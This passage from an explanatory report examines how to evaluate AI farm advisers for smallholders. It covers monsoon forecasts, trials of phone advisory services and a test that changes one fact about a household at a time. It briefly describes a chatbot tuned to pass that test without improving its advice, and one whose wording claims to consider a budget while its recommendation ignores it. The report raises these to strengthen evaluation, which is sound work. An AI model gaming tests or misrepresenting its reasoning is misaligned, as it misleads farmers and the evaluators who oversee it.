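| An early monsoon | −22% | −9% (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |
| An average monsoon | −3% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |
| A late monsoon | +21% (marginally significant) | +31% | +17 points |

The changes roughly cancel out when averaged over all the farmers. An adviser that had turned the same forecast into a single instruction, such as "plant more", would have given a third of them the wrong advice.

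Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the forecast villages, and an index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The welfare gain is small and only just statistically significant, but a forecast costs very little to send. Not every group clearly gained. Floods that July made the profit results harder to interpret. Among farmers who escaped the floods, J-PAL reports that the former optimists earned about $341 less from farming than similar farmers without the forecast. The estimate is imprecise, and these farmers had also planted less and perhaps worried less. The forecast happened to be exactly right that year, but tests on past seasons suggest that it is right about 73% of the time.

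Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give a general argument for sending probabilities. The first rains are sometimes a false start, and a dry spell then kills the seedlings. Suppose planting early gains a farmer G if the rains continue and costs her C if they don't. She should plant if the chance of a false start is below

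G / (G + C)

Suppose the gain is 20,000 francs. A farmer with irrigation might lose only 10,000 in a false start, so she should plant at any risk below 67%. A family that would have to borrow for new seed might lose 60,000, so it should wait unless the risk is below 25%. If the forecaster tells both that the risk is 30%, each can make the right choice. A single instruction such as "wait two weeks" would be wrong for one of them, and the forecaster can't tell which.

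In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states with forecasts of when the monsoon would start. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what farmers would already expect. In one region, for example, past records give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, but a farmer who can see that it hasn't started yet should put the chance at about 42%. More than a week ahead, the combined forecast beat this simple reasoning, but the AI models alone didn't reliably do so. A farmer who trusted those models alone could have ended up worse informed than before.

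The team also changed what it was predicting to match what farmers mean by the monsoon. In focus groups, farmers didn't count rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so Aitken and colleagues left early wet spells out of their definition. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that worked on the messages, tested several rounds of wording with farmers. The wording of a probability strongly affects how people understand it.

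That year the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts covered 28 squares of land, each about 200 km across. They predicted the pause, but in seven of the squares the rains had started before the first message went out.

In follow-up surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). The surveys relied on farmers' own reports and had no comparison group, and the Malawian farmers' responses showed that such reports can be too favourable. Michael Kremer, the economist who co-founded Precision Development and worked on the forecasts, has said they probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. The Telangana experiment makes large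 returns plausible, but nobody has measured the return for the 2025 programme.

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival. They cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) and come out every Wednesday, with an error of around four days (Rediff, 2026). The department's separate forecast for Kerala, where the monsoon first arrives, missed by about five days more than its stated margin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how the late rains shortened the time smallholders had for sowing, and points to limited irrigation as well as weak local advice. A better forecast can help farmers use a short sowing period, but it can't make up for a lack of irrigation.

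Information alone helps a farmer only if she knows what to do with it. Telangana's farmers have long experience of early and late monsoons, but telling a farmer that her soil has a pH of 4.9 is no help unless someone explains that she probably needs lime, and roughly how much.

### What Australian farmers did with decision tools

Australian researchers learned much of this before chatbots existed. From the 1970s onwards they built computer programs called decision support systems, which used facts about a farm to recommend what to do. One of the best known, SIRATAC, was used to advise cotton growers on when to spray for insects. Most farmers never tried such programs, and many who did stopped using them.

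McCown (2002), in *Changing systems for supporting farmers' decisions*, argued that farmers made little use of many decision-support programs mainly because scientists had designed them to replace the farmer's own decision process. A farmer deciding what to sow has to consider debts, machinery, the weather and how tired he is, and he is responsible for the result, so he has little reason to hand the decision to a program that considers only part of it. McCown thought this mattered more than the usual explanations, such as clumsy software and farmers' dislike of computers. Some programs also fell out of use because they had succeeded, as growers who had learned their rules no longer needed to run them.

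In the 1990s a group that included McCown tried a different approach, called FARMSCAPE, in Australia's north-eastern grain region. Farmers and their advisers measured the water and nitrogen in their own soil, then met with researchers, who ran the APSIM crop simulator to answer their questions. A farmer might ask whether to sow sorghum now, with the soil half full of water, or wait a month. The researchers would simulate both options on his field under decades of past weather and show him the range of harvests, and he would decide for himself.

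Farmers were sceptical until they saw the simulator reproduce harvests from fields they knew. After that, many found the sessions valuable, and some used them to work out rules of thumb they could apply without a computer. But like farmer field schools, the sessions took a lot of expert time for each farmer.

Yield Prophet put the same simulator on the web. The Birchip Cropping Group, a farmers' group in Victoria, developed it with government scientists in the early 2000s. A subscriber enters the soil, sowing date, fertiliser and rainfall for a field. During the season, the program shows the range of yields still possible and how extra nitrogen would change it. If the soil is dry and most of the simulated seasons end badly, the farmer may decide to save his money. He can take his overdraft into account when he decides, so the program doesn't need data on it.

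Its users have been a minority of Australian grain growers, who often pay a consultant to interpret the results. They run large commercial farms and can afford soil sampling. A smallholder with one hectare couldn't justify that expense, and her soil map may be wrong for her field.

Language models could reduce the cost, since a chatbot connected to a simulator could answer "What if I wait two weeks?" in Swahili for almost nothing. Before relying on the answer, a farmer would be wise to check, as the FARMSCAPE growers did, whether the program can correctly estimate last year's harvest on her own land.

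## How to test whether an AI adviser serves the farmer

Comparing an AI adviser's estimate with last year's harvest tests its predictions but not its goal. The adviser could predict every harvest correctly and still recommend a dose that leaves the family short of cash.

Developers can judge an adviser by at least seven measures. The table starts with the one that is quickest to collect and ends with the one closest to what a farmer wants.

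| Measure | What it asks | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Does the answer match an expert's? | The expert may have had a different goal |
| Relevance | Does it fit her crop, place and season? | It may not fit her budget |
| Use | How many farmers ask, and how often? | They may be asking again because the first answer was no help |
| Adoption | How many follow the advice? | The advice may be bad for them |
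| Yield | How much more do they harvest? | The extra crop may cost more than it is worth |
| Profit | How much more do they earn? | Unpaid family labour and losses in bad years |
| Household welfare over several seasons | Do they eat better, owe less and have more free time? | Who in the family gains, and slow damage to the soil |

A team can check a thousand answers in a few days, while measuring welfare takes years of household surveys.

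### Why adoption is a poor measure

Farmers have to follow advice to benefit from it, but a high adoption rate doesn't show that they benefit, because it counts following bad advice as a success. In the Kenyan fertiliser trials, an average farmer would have gained about 1,100 shillings from using half a teaspoon per planting hole and lost about 650 from using a full one. Suppose one chatbot recommends a full teaspoon and 700 of its 1,000 users follow the advice, while another recommends half a teaspoon and 400 of its 1,000 users do. The first chatbot has the higher adoption rate, but its users lose about 455,000 shillings in total, while the second chatbot's users gain about 440,000.

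Adoption is a more useful measure when other evidence already shows that a practice is profitable for nearly everyone who hears about it, but few recommendations to smallholders meet that standard.

Farmers' reports of adoption are also unreliable. In the Malawi voucher trial, nearly everyone in one group said they had followed the recommendations, but hardly anyone had. Digital Green cites a 2025 study by 60 Decibels in which 70% of farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. Most crops are still in the field at that point, so it is too early to tell whether the advice improved the harvest.

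It is better to ask the farmer the following year, when she knows what the advice cost her and what she harvested. Some farmers in Madagascar took up the System of Rice Intensification and later gave it up, and a survey in their first season would have counted them all as adopters.

### What benchmarks and user tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. Collis and colleagues present "golden" sets, which pair questions with reference answers, to test language models on smallholder farming. These sets can catch dangerous errors. For example, a question about weedkillers for sesame might have exposed the fault in the app that Wu used in Chuzhou.

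Benchmarks are much worse at detecting a wrong objective, because the reference answer is usually the same whoever asks. In Pethe's example, a farmer can't afford the recommended armyworm spray, but the app would still get full marks on a benchmark for the diagnosis, and probably for the treatment too.

Singh and colleagues report that FarmerChat successfully answered over 75% of queries. That suggests its library covered most of what farmers asked about, but it doesn't show whether the answers were useful to them.

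Some researchers check whether answers suit different farms. Cantonjos and Biswas (2026) compared ChatGPT with their own system, AgroAskAI, in which several AI agents draft and review each answer. They asked both systems 20 questions about adapting to climate change and counted useful features in the answers. Sixteen of AgroAskAI's answers gave options for both small and large farms, such as barrels or tanks for storing water, while nine of ChatGPT's took account of conditions on the farm. But a system that gave everyone both options would score well on this measure without knowing anything about the person asking.

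Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo (2025), in *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, test models on gender equality in Indian farming, which most agronomy questions omit. Women do much of India's farm work but have less access to land, credit and information, and the researchers worry that models trained on internet text will reinforce this. Testing what a model knows about gender is worthwhile, but a chatbot could explain women's land rights perfectly and then advise a woman with no land title to take out a loan that requires one. Testers therefore also need to ask it for farming advice as someone in that woman's position.

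The FarmerChat tests in India and Kenya come closer to this. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and Digital Green are running them from 2025 to 2027, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Researchers watch farmers and extension agents use the app in the field and note where they get confused. They also hold group discussions, run surveys and look at which users come back. A separate review assesses whether the answers are technically accurate and whether farmers could afford the recommendations, buy the inputs locally and find the labour.

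The official results are still to come. In one early observation, farmers trusted the app more when it agreed with their own experience and with advice they had already heard. Trust is therefore an awkward measure, because a chatbot could gain it by repeating the official package.

Farmers' own estimates of how much advice helped them are weaker evidence, because they never see the harvest they would have had without it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian system in which an extension officer verifies the AI's draft answer. In a survey of 36 farmers, the vast majority estimated that the system had helped them save most of their crop. The farmers also strongly agreed that the officer's check made them trust the answer more, which they are in a much better position to judge.

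### The gains reported for Virtual Agronomist

The World Bank credits Virtual Agronomist with profit gains of up to 4.7 times and yield increases of 1.6 times. iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025) reports an average yield gain of about 50% in the first season, "compared to traditional practices". Neither source describes a control group of similar farmers who did not receive the advice.

"Traditional practices" could refer to the same farmers' harvests a year earlier, in which case a gain from better rain would look like a gain from the advice. It could also refer to their neighbours' harvests, but people who sign up for an app may be better farmers to begin with, as the adopters of Bt cotton were in Maharashtra. A difference as large as the one in Maharashtra would account for more than half of a 50% gain.

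iSDA may instead have compared plots on the same farm, which would be much fairer. Even then, the result wouldn't show how much of the gain came from tailoring the advice. For rainfed maize, site-specific doses did far better than farmers' own practice but barely better than the blanket rate.

The profit figure is harder still to interpret. "Up to" describes the best result, and a ratio can be large because the farmer earned very little before. Suppose a farmer harvests 1,000 kg of maize, worth 125,000 francs at the Burkina Faso price, and has costs of 110,000, leaving a profit of 15,000. She then buys a bag of urea for 19,000 francs and harvests 1,600 kg. Her profit rises by 56,000 francs to 71,000, which is 4.7 times as much. For a neighbour with the same harvests but starting costs of 50,000, the same 56,000-franc gain raises profit from 75,000 to 131,000, which is 1.7 times as much.

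The advice may still work. Many African farmers use so little fertiliser that a good recommendation could easily raise yields by half. iSDA could make a stronger case by randomly choosing some new users to start a season later, then reporting the difference in average income per hectare between the two groups.

Such a comparison might still miss families the advice doesn't suit. The app asks farmers to mark the field's corners and describe its crop history, and sets fertiliser rates by the field's potential productivity, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Artificial intelligence in practice in Kenya*. iSDA also lists fertiliser prices, organic nutrients and a target yield among the things that go into a plan, but not the family's cash, spare labour or food needs.

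### Randomised trials of older phone services

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the advice, so keen farmers and good rain should be about as common among those who get it as among those who don't. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece by researchers who evaluated a digital advice service, counts more than 15 randomised trials of such advice in eight countries. It also reports that a meta-analysis, which combines results from similar studies, found higher yields overall.

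Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando ran one of the best-known trials, with cotton farmers in Gujarat, India. Farmers could call a hotline, listen to answers to other people's questions and receive weekly tips. J-PAL's *Phone-based technology for agricultural information delivery* reports that nearly 90% of those with access called the hotline for information over two years. Three quarters used information from a mobile phone to make farming decisions, 66 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

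Cole and Fernando's 2021 paper in *The Economic Journal* found that farmers made heavy use of a farm advice service and consistently took up the cotton inputs it recommended. But it found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits. Farm results vary so much that the trial may have missed a modest gain. Even so, measuring only use and adoption would have given far too favourable an impression of the service.

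Text messages have smaller effects. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and colleagues combined six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda in which texts encouraged farmers to buy inputs such as lime for acidic soil. The messages multiplied the odds of following the recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, the messages would raise the share to about 12%. Texts are so cheap that this can still be worthwhile, provided the lime earns those farmers more than it costs. The researchers used purchase records, which are more reliable than farmers' own reports of whether they followed the advice.

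The estimated benefits of weather forecasts sent by text message are larger. The Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023) puts the benefit of day-ahead forecasts in Benin at $104 to $356 per farmer per year, from higher yields and lower labour costs. In Colombia, forecasts combined with price information saved an estimated $104 to $281 in labour costs, though this estimate is imprecise.

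The Odisha government's free phone service, which has reached 7 million farmers, shows why a test should cover bad seasons as well as average ones. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised access to it among 13,675 rice farmers in five districts. Yields rose modestly, while the likelihood of losing a crop fell substantially, mostly in areas hit by certain types of bad weather. Precision Development's *Impact evaluation of digital extension platform* reports a reduction in severe crop loss of up to 21% in affected areas. A trial in a year of good weather could have shown very little effect.

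The researchers also took two precautions that an AI trial could copy. Precision Development's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* reports that they limited access to 15% of farming households in each *panchayat* (the area of a village council), so that less of the advice would reach the comparison group. They then checked farmers' reported yields against satellite measurements of vegetation. The main results held up, though the satellite method needs improvement.

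### Does personal advice do better?

Much of the case for AI advisers assumes that personal advice is better than generic advice. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024) tested this with human agronomists in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*. In half of 257 villages in India and Kenya, farmers could send photographs of their crops and get individual advice. Farmers in the other villages received generic messages.

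Over three seasons, personal advice did no better on yields, crop damage, profit or income. Adoption barely changed, apart from slightly lower use of fertiliser and pesticide. Farmers who read more of the messages had better results in both groups, but this may be because they were more committed farmers.

This is a serious warning for anyone selling personalisation, but it isn't conclusive. Farmers who got individual advice didn't find it any more personal or relevant than the others found theirs, so the two services may have been similar in practice. The agronomists also tailored their advice to a photograph of the crop, which can show yellow leaves but not that a family has run out of cash.

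### Trials of AI chatbots

No finished randomised trial of a language-model chatbot for smallholders seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Several are under way.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a two-season trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The trial ends in March 2027. Its primary outcomes, by which researchers commit to judging it, are use of advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Measuring decision-making ability could provide some of the missing evidence on deskilling. Income, consumption and food security are secondary outcomes.

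A second FarmerChat trial covers 317 villages in Ethiopia and runs until January 2028. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, will compare villages where extension agents learn to use the app, villages where agents also introduce it to farmers, and villages with neither. The adoption measures include use of chemical fertiliser. If FarmerChat correctly tells some families that fertiliser won't pay on their land, that advice will count against the app on this measure.

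The trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 21% rise in farm revenue. On the same assumptions, it would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a 10% rise, even though a rise of that size would be an excellent result for a free app. Revenue also does not include what farmers spend.

A trial in northern Nigeria, described in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026), comes closest to testing the objective itself. All 1,680 households, in 240 villages, can use an AI chatbot. In a quarter of the villages, the chatbot gives a standard fertiliser recommendation and a single estimate of the return. In the others, it also explains how harvests and prices vary and takes risk into account. Some farmers in those villages also watch a short video or play an investment game. The researchers will compare yields and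 gross margins (income after input costs) as well as fertiliser use. Because every household gets a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller Kenyan pilot, due to end in January 2027, that combines AI advice with digital tools for coordinating farmers and the local entrepreneurs who serve them. If incomes rise, researchers won't know whether the advice or the coordination tools were responsible until a planned larger trial adds a group that gets only the advice.

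Developers will probably replace the models behind these chatbots before the results come out. The trials will still be useful evidence on whether farmers act on a chatbot's advice and whether it can raise incomes, but they won't have tested the version farmers are using by then.

### Changing the household and keeping the field

Testers can check an adviser's objective without waiting for a harvest. They can describe the same field several times, change one fact about the farm family each time, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

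On the invented hectare of maize, the farmer can use manure, one bag of urea or three. Manure needs no cash but takes 15 days of work. One bag of urea costs 19,000 francs and three cost 57,000, and neither option takes more than four days. Three bags earn slightly more than manure on average, but only manure brings in over 100,000 francs in a dry year.

Before running the test, agronomists and farmers agree on which plan suits each family:

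| Household | Cash (francs) | Spare days | Income it needs from the field in a dry year (francs) | Suitable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 5 | None, because it has a steady wage | Three bags |
| B | 25,000 | 5 | None | One bag |
| C | 25,000 | 20 | None | Manure |
| D | 80,000 | 20 | None | Three bags or manure |
| E | 80,000 | 20 | 100,000 for food | Manure |

A and B differ only in cash, B and C only in labour, and D and E only in how much they need in a dry year. An adviser that maximises only average income will recommend three bags to all five. That suits A and D, so it would score perfectly on a benchmark that included only those two households. An adviser that always recommends manure would be right for three of the five, even though it also ignores the family's circumstances. Testers should check whether the advice changes between households as well as how often it is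 right.

Testers should score the plan the chatbot recommends rather than its wording, because it might write "since your budget is limited" to household B and then recommend three bags anyway.

A chatbot's answers vary, so testers should ask about each household perhaps 20 times. If the chatbot recommends three bags to A 14 times and to B 12 times, the difference could easily be chance. If it recommends three bags to A 19 times and to B only once, the cash is clearly affecting its advice. Testers should also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the farmer's name, to check that the advice stays the same.

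Running the test in two ways helps show why a chatbot fails. In one, the tester states all the facts at the start. In the other, she asks only how to fertilise her maize, and reveals the family's cash, labour and food needs only if the chatbot asks. A chatbot that passes only when given all the facts at the start needs to ask more questions, and a new standing instruction might be enough to fix that. One that fails even with all the facts may have the wrong objective, or may just be bad at arithmetic. To check its arithmetic, the tester can ask which plans household B can pay for. If the chatbot recommended three bags but now correctly answers that the household can't afford them, bad arithmetic didn't cause the failure.

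A chatbot could pass this test and still give bad advice. The expected answers depend on the harvest figures, which may be wrong for a real field. Real farmers don't describe themselves as neatly as household B, and some won't want to tell an app how much money they have. The test also covers only the goals its designers thought of. For example, the table wouldn't show that the wife does all 15 days of extra work under the manure plan. Only a field trial can show whether families who follow the advice end up better off.

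Developers could also tune a chatbot to these five households until it passed, without improving its advice to anyone else. An outside tester should keep some households secret and change the numbers each time.

A pass doesn't stay valid for long. Cantonjos and Biswas ran their ChatGPT comparison between June and August 2025, and a farmer who opens ChatGPT now gets a newer model. But testing five households with two ways of asking, 20 times each, takes only 200 conversations, which software can run in an afternoon. A ministry that pays for a chatbot could ask for a new test whenever the developer changes the model, the documents or the instructions.
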